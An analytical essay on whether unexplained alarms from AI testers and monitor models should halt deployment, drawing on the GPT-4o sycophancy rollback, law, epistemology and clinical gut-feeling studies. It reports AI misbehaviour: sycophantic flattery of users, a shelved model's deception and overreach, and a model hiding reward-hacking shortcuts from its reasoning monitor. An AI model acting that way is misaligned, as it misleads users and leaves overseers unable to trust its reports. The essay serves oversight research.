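# Unexplained alarms from trusted overseers as grounds for halting AI deployment

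## What an unexplained alarm is, and a case from 2025

Companies that build AI systems assign people and models to watch those systems for trouble. These overseers can be experts who spend days talking to a new chatbot before its release, or monitor models, which are models or trained detectors that score another system's outputs or internal states. Overseers can usually support an objection with evidence, such as a harmful answer or a failed test. An unexplained alarm is an overseer's signal that something is wrong, given without reasons that others can check. Whoever controls the deployment must then decide whether the signal justifies a halt, which can range from delaying a launch by a day to withdrawing a released model.

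OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced that decision in April 2025 and afterwards published an account of how it chose.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update combines many small training changes that staff have tested separately. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with whatever they believe.

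Before launch, the update went through several checks. Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of tasks. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, the company gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their ratings and usage. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company internally called a "vibe check".

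The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that those users were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no metric to compare with the testers' impression. It relied on the good metrics over a few subjective objections.

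The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists some of the replies they reported: the chatbot praised an absurd business idea, endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, and told another, who described hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

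In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said that launching had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements. It promised to treat behavioural problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to block launches on the basis of indirect measures or qualitative evidence alone, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison drew the same lesson in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where he said the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

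The commitment is strong for a company to make in public, but it is vague. OpenAI did not specify whose feeling counts, how many testers must share it, how long a block lasts or what ends it. The wording covers behaviour issues that are hard to measure exactly, but a tester who can only report that a model feels off has not yet named an issue. Outsiders also had little means of checking. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had arranged no independent verification of its fixes, and listed who had authorised the launch among the open questions. The following month, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, a staff memo moved the Model Behavior team, the roughly 14 researchers who had run the vibe check, into the larger group that improves models after their initial training. The testers therefore began reporting to the head of the group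 whose products they test.

### How far the case goes

Accounts differ on how well the testers could explain their alarm. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found the candidate version, known internally as HH, to be off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe HH as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts can be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but never recorded it as a formal finding. If the newspaper's sources are right, though, the testers had at least part of an explanation but no measurement. The case is then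 less an example of an intuition that testers couldn't put into words than of how a company treats a stated concern with no metric to support it.

It is also unclear how much a halt would have achieved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly said the same of "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the company had listened to its testers, users would have avoided a few days of the worst version but continued to use one with a milder form of the same fault. The larger benefit would have come from what the company did with the delay, such as developing a test for sycophancy. This was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

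The most serious limit of this case is selection, since everyone knows about this vague feeling because it turned out to be right. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher who writes about how companies train language models, points out that models that feel weird are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is off. He mentions Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model that many programmers found odd but whose faults he considers minor. He criticizes OpenAI's decision but still writes that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky".

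Anthropic's own record is skewed in the same way. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, its programming assistant, felt less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, one of them a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product had reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar episode in August and September 2025. The people complaining were customers, not appointed overseers, but the comparison is still useful because their impressions were right and the tests had missed the fault. In both documents, though, Anthropic says that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. That variation presumably includes many complaints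 with no fault behind them, which are missing from this record because companies rarely publish a postmortem when there was no fault.

### Why an alarm comes without an explanation

Doctors have studied the wordless kind of alarm longest. In the focus groups of *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, Dutch general practitioners described a "sense of alarm", often felt physically in the abdomen or the heart. They felt that something was wrong with a patient and that somebody had to intervene, but had no objective arguments for it. There was little evidence at the time on whether the feeling had diagnostic value, so Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009) polled 27 Dutch and Belgian doctors over four rounds in *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice* to agree on a definition precise enough to measure. OpenAI's testers similarly had long experience of how the model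 ought to behave, and they noticed a departure from that behavior before they could describe it.

Such feelings usually have some basis. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* reviews studies in which doctors rarely had gut feelings about cancer when a patient had no symptoms. The doctors usually had some evidence but could not explain why it alarmed them. An alarm can therefore be partly explained, and a halting rule that sorts alarms only into explained and unexplained will misclassify many real ones.

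A monitor model can also fail to explain an alarm because it outputs only a number. For *PinSieve* (2026), a system that screens online content for quality, its developers chose this design. They trained the model on written rationales but had it output only a score, which sends an item to human review if it passes a threshold, because they wanted a cheap output that staff could easily audit. Other detectors have no rationale to leave out, because they read patterns in a model's internal activity that nobody has translated into words. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cautions that such a detector can separate bad cases from good ones almost perfectly in a test (0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect) without having identified the malicious content itself. It may have learned some other feature that happened to accompany the malicious cases in that test.

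Other overseers know what is wrong but are not allowed to say. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a government tester with a security clearance might warn a company about a model and be forbidden to give the reason. Privacy rules can have a similar effect. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had encountered the problem. A company can often solve these access problems by finding someone both sides trust who is allowed to see the reasons for the alarm. A clearance does not help when an overseer cannot put a perception into words or when the alarm is only a score. The term "unexplained alarm" covers only those two situations, not withheld knowledge.

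### Measuring an alarm

If an alarm carries no reasons, its weight as evidence has to come from the overseer's record. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 model updates and 20 of them have a serious fault. The *base rate*, the share of all reviewed systems that have a serious fault, is 2%. A tester raises an alarm on 12 of the 20 faulty updates, so her *hit rate*, the share of faulty systems on which she raises an alarm, is 60%. She also raises an alarm on 98 of the 980 sound updates, so her *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound systems on which she raises an alarm, is 10%. The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 6, and it is the factor by which her alarm multiplies the odds of a fault. But only 12 of her 110 alarms are right, because faults are rare.

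The invented figures are plausible. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* followed 1,487 patients of 155 Spanish doctors. The doctors felt a sense of alarm in 22% of all consultations, and it had a hit rate of 59% for cancer after two months. Automated monitors check so many actions that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a monitor with a 1% rate, which produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

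None of these quantities is known for OpenAI's testers. The company has described one alarm about one faulty update. Its May 2025 account mentions five major updates to GPT-4o but includes no record of testers' impressions of the others. If the testers had also called several harmless updates slightly off, their alarm in April was weak evidence. If they raised no concern about GG in March, that counts as a miss.

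A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a coding assistant cannot delete customers' data because it has read-only access, and cite tests of the access controls. OpenAI's framework requires something similar, a written justification of why a model's most severe risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. An unexplained alarm is hard to include in such a document because it casts doubt on the conclusion without identifying a flaw in any particular step.

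### Three positions

One position is that nobody should halt a deployment without reasons that others can check. Engineers can test a stated reason, fix the fault it identifies and know when they have finished. A halt based on a feeling has no obvious end, and it can hide a grudge or an interest in a rival project. OpenAI halted a release for stated reasons in September 2026, when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond the task. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions. The decision shows that OpenAI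 will give up a launch over measured faults, but it does not test the promise of 2025, which was about faults that no evaluation had caught. Companies have evaluations only for the problems somebody thought of, so the strength of the case for requiring reasons depends on how often serious faults lie outside those evaluations.

A second position is that a proven track record is enough. On this view, a halting rule should treat an overseer like an instrument. If her alarms have reliably separated faulty systems from sound ones, it does not matter that she cannot explain them, much as a doctor may act on a laboratory test without knowing its chemistry. The rule would admit very good testers and detectors and exclude confident ones with no record. This position depends on whether anyone can establish such a record, which may be hard because serious faults are rare and the next one may not resemble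 those the overseer has judged correctly before.

Under the third position, an alarm can justify a review or a short pause, but anything longer needs reasons that the review has found. OpenAI adopted a rule of this type for work inside the company in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company wrote the rule for training runs, evaluations and other tool use during development, where a pause is much less disruptive than a cancelled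 launch, and it did not state what evidence would end a pause.

OpenAI's promise about launches goes further than this third position because it sets no time limit on a block, and it doesn't require the track record that the second position does. A short pause is the easiest of these powers to grant, but it helps only if reviewers can find the reason for the alarm before the pause ends. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the Claude Code bug that discarded the model's reasoning, even though it had a live product and user complaints to work from.

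## Deciding whether to require reasons

Anyone who writes a halting rule has to decide early whether an alarm given without reasons counts for anything. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about the more general question of whether a person can be justified in a belief she cannot defend.

### Reliability without reasons

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Its best-known statement is Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). A woman who recognises a friend across the street is justified in believing he is there, because eyesight is reliable at that distance and in that light. She does not need a theory of vision, and she would probably struggle to list the features she recognised him by.

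The standard example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex while males and females still look almost alike. In the philosophers' version, the expert sorts them correctly without knowing how. A farmer who buys the sorted chicks and watches them grow up still learns how often the expert is right. That gives him good evidence about the next chick, and an explanation from the expert would add little to it.

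Real chicken-sexers have a skill that can, in good part, be explained in a sentence. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that experts sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, and it describes a small structure whose shape, convex or not, indicates the sex. Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 photographs, including some rare and difficult cases, to people who had never done the job. These novices got 60.5% right at first and 84% after learning where to look and what shape to look for. A sample of experts got 72%. An overseer who can't explain her alarm may also be relying on something that can largely be put into words.

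Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). He imagines Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable under normal conditions. Norman has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. He comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour argues that Norman is still irrational to hold the belief because, as far as Norman can tell, it would be true only by luck. Goldman later agreed that Norman lacks justification, but said this was because Norman had failed to ask himself whether he had any sign of such a power.

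In a halting decision, however, whoever controls the deployment needs the justification, and she may have evidence of reliability that Norman lacks. Suppose an assistant has recorded and checked Norman's last 200 pronouncements, and 190 were right. The assistant has an ordinary reason to believe the next one and can show the record to anyone who doubts it. BonJour's objection concerns what is rational from Norman's own point of view, so it doesn't undermine the assistant's reason. It does apply to a company that has never logged its testers' alarms, because the company has no way to know whether its testers are excellent, even if they are.

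Even a good record of a tester's past alarms can leave unclear which new alarms it should be used to judge. Conee and Feldman raised this problem in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). One alarm belongs to many classes, such as this tester's alarms, her alarms about chatbots, or her alarms after less than an hour of testing. Each class has its own accuracy, and reliabilism does not determine which one matters. A tester who has caught eight of ten harmful changes in a chatbot's tone might have no skill at spotting a coding agent that hides failed tests. A halting rule that relies on track records must specify in advance which record counts for which kind of alarm.

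### A detective's hunch and a dog's alert

American courts treat unexplained signals from police officers and from dogs differently when deciding whether they justify interfering with someone. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In the Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the signal came from Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with 39 years in the police. He noticed two men on a street corner and could not say precisely what first drew his eye, testifying that they "didn't look right to me at the time". From a shop entrance, he watched them take turns walking past the same window and looking in, five or six times each, and talking after each trip. They walked off after 10 to 12 minutes. McFadden now suspected they were planning a robbery, so he followed them, asked for their names, patted down their coats and found two revolvers.

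The Court upheld the search because of the pacing, peering and conferring. It held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", and that a judge should give no weight to an "inchoate and unparticularized suspicion or 'hunch'". McFadden's first feeling therefore could not help justify the search, although it was the reason he stood and watched. The Court did not object to his watching for that reason, and even remarked that an officer of his experience would have done poor police work if he had failed to investigate further.

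Forty-five years later, in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which FindLaw reproduces, the signal came from Aldo, a German shepherd trained to smell five drugs, who alerted at the door handle of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer searched the truck and found none of the five drugs, but found the ingredients for making methamphetamine. On a later stop Aldo alerted to the truck again, and the officer found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court ruled that the alert could not justify a search without extensive documentation, including records of how often the dog had alerted in the field when no drugs were there. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that if a genuine organisation has tested a dog in a controlled setting and certified it, a court can presume that its alert gives *probable cause*, the standard for a full search. The defendant can then challenge the quality of the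 test, the dog's performance in it or the circumstances of the particular alert.

The Court preferred controlled tests to field records because field records can omit a dog's misses and make correct alerts look like errors. If a dog walks past a car with drugs in it, the officer does not search, and the miss is never recorded. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have correctly smelled drugs that were there an hour earlier. In a test, the trainer knows where the drugs are. AI companies' records have similar defects. If a tester fails to flag a faulty update, the company does not notice her miss until users find the fault. If she raises an alarm and the company responds by retraining the model, it may never learn whether she was right about the original.

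What the stopped person stands to lose does not seem to explain the split between the two cases. Terry was patted down in a public street, which the Court called a "serious intrusion upon the sanctity of the person", while Harris had his truck searched. Yet searching a vehicle for drugs requires probable cause, and a brief stop and pat-down requires only *reasonable suspicion*, a weaker standard. A tested dog's unexplained alert can meet the higher standard, while an experienced detective's feeling cannot meet even the lower one. The stakes matter more for how police may obtain an alert. LibreTexts' *Terry v. Ohio (1968)* includes notes on *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), in which the Court ruled that an officer had unlawfully extended an essentially finished traffic stop so that a dog could sniff the car.

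A better explanation is that in each case a judge had something to check. In *Terry* it was the detective's account of what the men did, and in *Harris* it was the dog's training record. McFadden had long experience, but nobody had tested how often his suspicions were right. The Court never had to decide whether a hunch would count if it came from someone whose accuracy had been tested, so the two cases are consistent with a rule that accepts either reasons or a test. Neither supports a rule that accepts seniority or sincerity instead, and the Court said explicitly in *Terry* that an officer's good faith is not enough.

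Trust in the alarm then depends mostly on the quality of the test, and the Court set no standard for it. The privacy group EPIC had argued in a brief in the case that new investigative techniques need background research and national standards to establish their reliability. Harris's lawyers asked whether Aldo's training had included enough blind tests, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are and so cannot prompt the dog, but too late for the Court to consider. The same question applies to a company that builds a monitor model, tests it and relies on the result.

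A good test record cannot show whether a tester's alarms rest on grounds that nobody should act on. *Following the Script* (Fagan and Geller, 2015) recounts a study from the 1960s in which an officer found a young man suspicious because he was Black and wearing dark glasses at midnight. If officers must give reasons, a judge can reject such a stop even if the officer's stops often lead to arrests. An AI tester might similarly distrust everything a rival team produces and be right often enough to keep a respectable record. A company can accept that risk from testers it has appointed. It is harder to ask the same of outsiders who lose a service because of a halt, and who can contest a stated reason much more easily than a feeling.

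### When stated reasons become a formality

If a rule requires reasons, people will give them, and some of those reasons will be worth little. Lerner (2005), in *Reasonable Suspicion and Mere Hunches*, called the legal division between facts and intuitions "built on sand". In the version published a year later, Lerner (2006) pointed out that months pass before a court examines a police stop, and by then an officer can easily construct an objective reason for it, such as a bulge in a jacket or a furtive gesture. The system rewards officers who are good at this and penalises those who are less articulate or more candid. Lerner would give less weight to officers' later explanations and more to how many criminals they detect per stop.

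This applies the second position from the previous section to the police. *Reasonable Suspicion and the Exclusionary Rule*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, immediately objected that Lerner had overlooked the critical reason courts require articulable facts. Counting successes is also difficult in practice, because a judge who hears a motion to exclude evidence sees only the searches that found evidence. Somebody else has to record the stops that found nothing. The officer in *Harris* had recorded only the alerts that led to arrests.

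Fagan and Geller used records of 4.4 million police stops in New York to study the effects of requiring officers to give reasons. Officers chose from a printed menu of reasons and could add a short description. Over time their choices settled into recurring patterns, which varied with the suspect's race and the neighbourhood. Fagan and Geller conclude that officers had developed shared scripts, which defeat the requirement's purpose of making an officer justify stopping a particular person. The comparison with AI testers is imperfect, because the police department also pressed officers to make more stops, while testers are more likely to face pressure to stay quiet. Still, testers who must select a listed reason before anyone will listen to them have a similar incentive to learn which reasons get a hearing.

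### Whether people know what alarmed them

An honest overseer can also give a wrong reason. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, so position influenced them. No shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" became about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

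Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' explanations with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described, and the two groups tended to give the same answers. This suggests that the participants were applying the same common-sense theories as everyone else rather than observing the causes of their own behaviour, which would explain why their accounts sounded reasonable but missed the actual cause.

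Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, went further and had people defend choices they had not made. The 120 volunteers looked at pairs of photographed faces and pointed to the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. The volunteers detected no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained the choice anyway, sometimes by features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as their explanations of real choices. This is the most worrying result for a halting rule, because a reviewer reading the explanations would have had little chance of telling the real ones from the invented ones.

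These were quick, low-stakes choices by people with no special training. An experienced tester with a week to examine a model may know her own reasons better. The failures were also in explaining why people chose as they did. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work, and go wrong mainly when they have to infer why they did something. A tester who says "I slowed down at this answer" is reporting what she noticed as she worked. If she adds "It bothered me because it was too agreeable," she is inferring a cause, and may be mistaken even if the answer really was too agreeable.

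Putting a perception into words can also interfere with it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) named this effect in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*. Their participants watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then wrote a description of the robber's face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did not. Later studies suggested a smaller effect, so Alogna and colleagues (2014) ran a replication across dozens of laboratories in *Registered Replication Report*. Writing a description lowered the identification rate by 4 points when participants wrote it straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, and by 16 points when they waited 20 minutes to write it and saw the line-up soon afterwards.

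So the effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. Its cause is less clear. Because the robber was always in the line-up, the experiment can't show whether describing him made people's memory worse or made them less willing to pick anyone. Either would matter for an alarm, because a tester who has to write a justification might remember what she noticed less clearly, or might decide not to object. An easy precaution against both is to record the alarm and its strength before asking her to describe anything, and to get the description the same day. The 16-point effect was measured on recognizing faces, and there is no reason to expect one of the same size in chatbot testing.

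### Whether models report what drove them

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company could ask a monitor model to do the same before it raises an alarm. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how complete such reasoning is. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length was not a sign of completeness.

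In October 2026, Google reported that it had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well as to its work (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the safety report that Google published with the model. The training run was small and did not feed into any product. During the run, terms associated with such cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention its shortcuts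 less often.

Counting admissions during the run would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Google cites this episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Similarly, if developers train a monitor to give explanations that reviewers accept, the explanations may become acceptable without any change in what triggers the alarm.

Before the penalty had its effect, though, that model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, a far higher rate than the 2025 models showed for their hints. That is encouraging, but the two measurements used different models and tasks, so they don't establish a trend. Part of the difference may come from whether the model needed written reasoning to do the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had much more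 trouble hiding their intentions when the task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. A monitor may likewise need written steps to work out from a long log what an agent did, but it doesn't need them to score a short message at a glance, and any rationale it adds there is closer to the shoppers' remarks about the stockings.

### What reasons are still good for

Reasons are still useful, even though the experiments show that people and models are unreliable at identifying the causes of their own judgements. A company that has received an alarm mostly needs to know about the product, and it can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis to test. If engineers look for flattery because a tester complained of it, and they find it, it doesn't matter whether flattery was what actually made her uneasy. The company can then give the explanation to people who don't trust the tester at all, and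 the explanation can help engineers catch the same fault in the next update. An unexplained alarm doesn't provide these benefits, even when its source has an excellent track record.

Reasons also allow a decision-maker to reject an alarm on its merits. A tester might say that a model seems evasive about its instructions, and a developer might reply that the company told the model to keep them confidential. Without the reason, that misunderstanding would look like a serious warning. Reasons can also help the person raising an alarm to be believed. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which nurses valued scores based on vital signs partly because the scores gave their concerns credibility with colleagues from other professions.

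The danger is that a company will dismiss an alarm once it has refuted the stated reason. If OpenAI had investigated the change in tone that worried some of its testers in April 2025, judged it acceptable and closed the matter, it would have missed the sycophancy. If the stated reason may not be the real cause of an alarm, refuting it should only partly reduce the company's concern. How much depends on how well the overseer's past reasons have matched the faults that were found, and a company can learn this only if it records reasons and faults separately.

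A halting rule should therefore not require overseers to give reasons for an alarm, but any reasons they do give should be investigated first. If an overseer has neither reasons nor a track record, her alarm is weak evidence, and the sensible response is to look for one or the other. Requiring reasons from everyone would exclude some of the best alarms and lead overseers to invent reasons for the rest.

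### What to ask an overseer

Nurses have faced this problem for longer than AI testers. Many hospitals have a rapid response team that comes to a ward when a patient's vital signs cross set limits, and some let a nurse call the team because she is worried, even if every measurement is normal. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies to establish what that worry consists of. They extracted 170 terms for it, merged synonyms to get 37 signs, and grouped the signs under 10 indicators. Several indicators are physical, such as changes in breathing, changes in circulation and new pain. Others include agitation, a recovery that is not going as expected, and a patient who says he feels unwell. The last indicator, knowing without a rationale, covers nurses who reported only a gut feeling or a certainty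 that something was wrong.

So nurses can put most of what they call worry into words with some help, but not all of it. Eleven of the 18 studies recorded knowing without a rationale, and no other indicator appeared in more. But it appeared in none of the five studies that analysed records of actual calls to the team. One plausible explanation is that nurses who call give whatever reason they think the team will accept. If so, a company that reviews only its formal alarm records will underestimate how often its testers act on a feeling. Douw and colleagues caution that the evidence is mostly retrospective, and it was unclear when they wrote whether allowing nurses to call because they were worried improved patients' outcomes. Their list is a guide to what worried people notice, but it doesn't establish which of those signs predict trouble.

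Many of the nurses' phrases are comparisons. A patient is "just a bit paler", or does not have his normal face. Byrne and colleagues, who analysed 22 articles on the same subject, also describe nurses' knowledge of the patient as the baseline they work from. Such comparisons suggest questions that an overseer can answer without a theory of what is wrong.

The overseer should first record how strong her alarm is, before she discusses it with anyone or tries to describe it. A number is best, such as her estimate of the chance that a month's investigation would find a serious fault, because the company can later compare such numbers with what it found. Next, she should record which conversations, kinds of task and lines of an answer gave her the feeling. She should then say what she is comparing the system with, such as last month's version, a competitor's model or her own idea of how it ought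 to behave. Finally, she should say what would make the feeling go away.

Suppose a tester feels uneasy about a new version of a coding assistant and puts the chance of a serious fault at 30%. She marks three long sessions and says her unease began after a failed test in each. She thinks the previous version would have stopped and told her, and she would relax if she saw this one report a failure plainly. She has not said what is wrong with the assistant, and may not know. But engineers can now give both versions 50 tasks with tests that are bound to fail and count how often each version reports the failure. If the new version does as well as the old one, she can read the transcripts and say whether she is still uneasy.

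Her answer about what would remove the alarm deserves the least trust, because it is a prediction about her own mind, and the stocking experiment gives little reason to trust such predictions. It is better to make the change and ask her again, ideally without telling her which version she is looking at. Engineers don't need a prediction from a monitor model. They can delete or reword one passage at a time and rerun the monitor to see which changes lower the score. This shows which passages the score depends on, even if nobody can yet explain why they matter.

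A list of prompts modelled on the 10 indicators would help less experienced testers, who may notice something but lack the words for it. It could also become a menu of reasons like New York's. To make that less likely, the form should include an option for knowing without a rationale, and the company should respond just as quickly when testers choose it. Somebody should also reread the answers every few months, since testers who start describing different models in the same words are probably fitting their answers to the form.

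## Testing the unexplained alarms of human experts

OpenAI has not published a track record of its testers' alarms, but medical researchers have compiled several for doctors and nurses. The likelihood ratios in these records range from about 2 to 40, and the reasons they vary matter for testing overseers.

### Gut feelings about sick children

In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) analysed 3,890 visits by acutely ill children to family doctors and paediatricians in Flanders. At the end of each visit, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the child's history and the examination. Doctors also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. The researchers then searched hospital records for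 confirmed serious infections, such as pneumonia.

The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these children later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six. The hit rate was therefore 33% and the false-alarm rate 1.3% (44 of 3,363), which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. The chance of a serious infection was about 1 in 560 among all 3,369 children and 1 in 23 among those the doctors had a gut feeling about.

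Two children are too few for a precise estimate. If the doctors had sensed something wrong in only one of them, the ratio would have been about 13, and if they had sensed it in a third such child, it would have been about 38. The researchers also counted a doctor who answered "unsure" as having had the feeling. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 7.9 to 82.0. Still, even a ratio of 7.9 would be a good reason to examine a child again.

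The doctors did not always act on the feeling. They did not refer nine of the 21 children in the whole study who turned out to have a serious infection at the first visit. In four of those nine cases, the doctor had felt that something was wrong. One of the four children had pneumonia, which the doctor had mistaken for an asthma attack.

Doctors were far more likely to have the feeling when a parent thought that this illness was different from earlier ones, so they were partly passing on the judgement of someone who knew the child better. An AI tester who has been reading users' complaints may likewise be passing on the users' judgement. If so, a company that counts her alarm and the complaints as separate evidence will count some of it twice.

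In a much larger English study, clinicians' gut feelings only weakly predicted hospital admission. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,377 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors and nurses reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 1,706 of them, or 20%. Of these, 30 went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 48 of the other 6,671. These counts give a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

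Even that small effect nearly disappeared when the researchers took account of other predictors of admission, such as the child's age, wheezing and laboured breathing. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of admission with and without the feeling, fell from 2.47 to 1.11, where 1 means no association. The feeling was also fairly predictable from the recorded symptoms and signs and the clinician's years since qualifying. Given one child who had prompted it and one who had not, a statistical model using this information correctly identified which was which 82% of the time. Crackling sounds in the chest were the strongest predictor of the feeling.

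The English clinicians were therefore responding to real illness, but their feeling added nothing detectable to what they had already written on the form. Whether a feeling adds to the existing record is also the more demanding test for an AI tester, because a company that already has evaluation results needs to know what she adds to them. The clinicians' feeling still had a large influence on treatment. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them the feeling and 26% of the others, and the difference remained large after adjustment for how ill the children seemed. If the antibiotics kept some children out of hospital, they would have hidden part of the feeling's value, though Turnbull and colleagues cite two studies in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

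### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gut feeling. The Flemish result concerned feelings that contradicted the doctor's own assessment. The English clinicians answered yes or no at the end of a form on which they had just listed the child's symptoms, and Turnbull and colleagues suspect that many took the question to mean whether the child was significantly ill. They also tested something close to the Flemish definition by looking at the 242 children whom clinicians had rated as mildly ill but still felt uneasy about. They again found no association with admission, but with so few children they could not rule out an odds ratio as high as 4.

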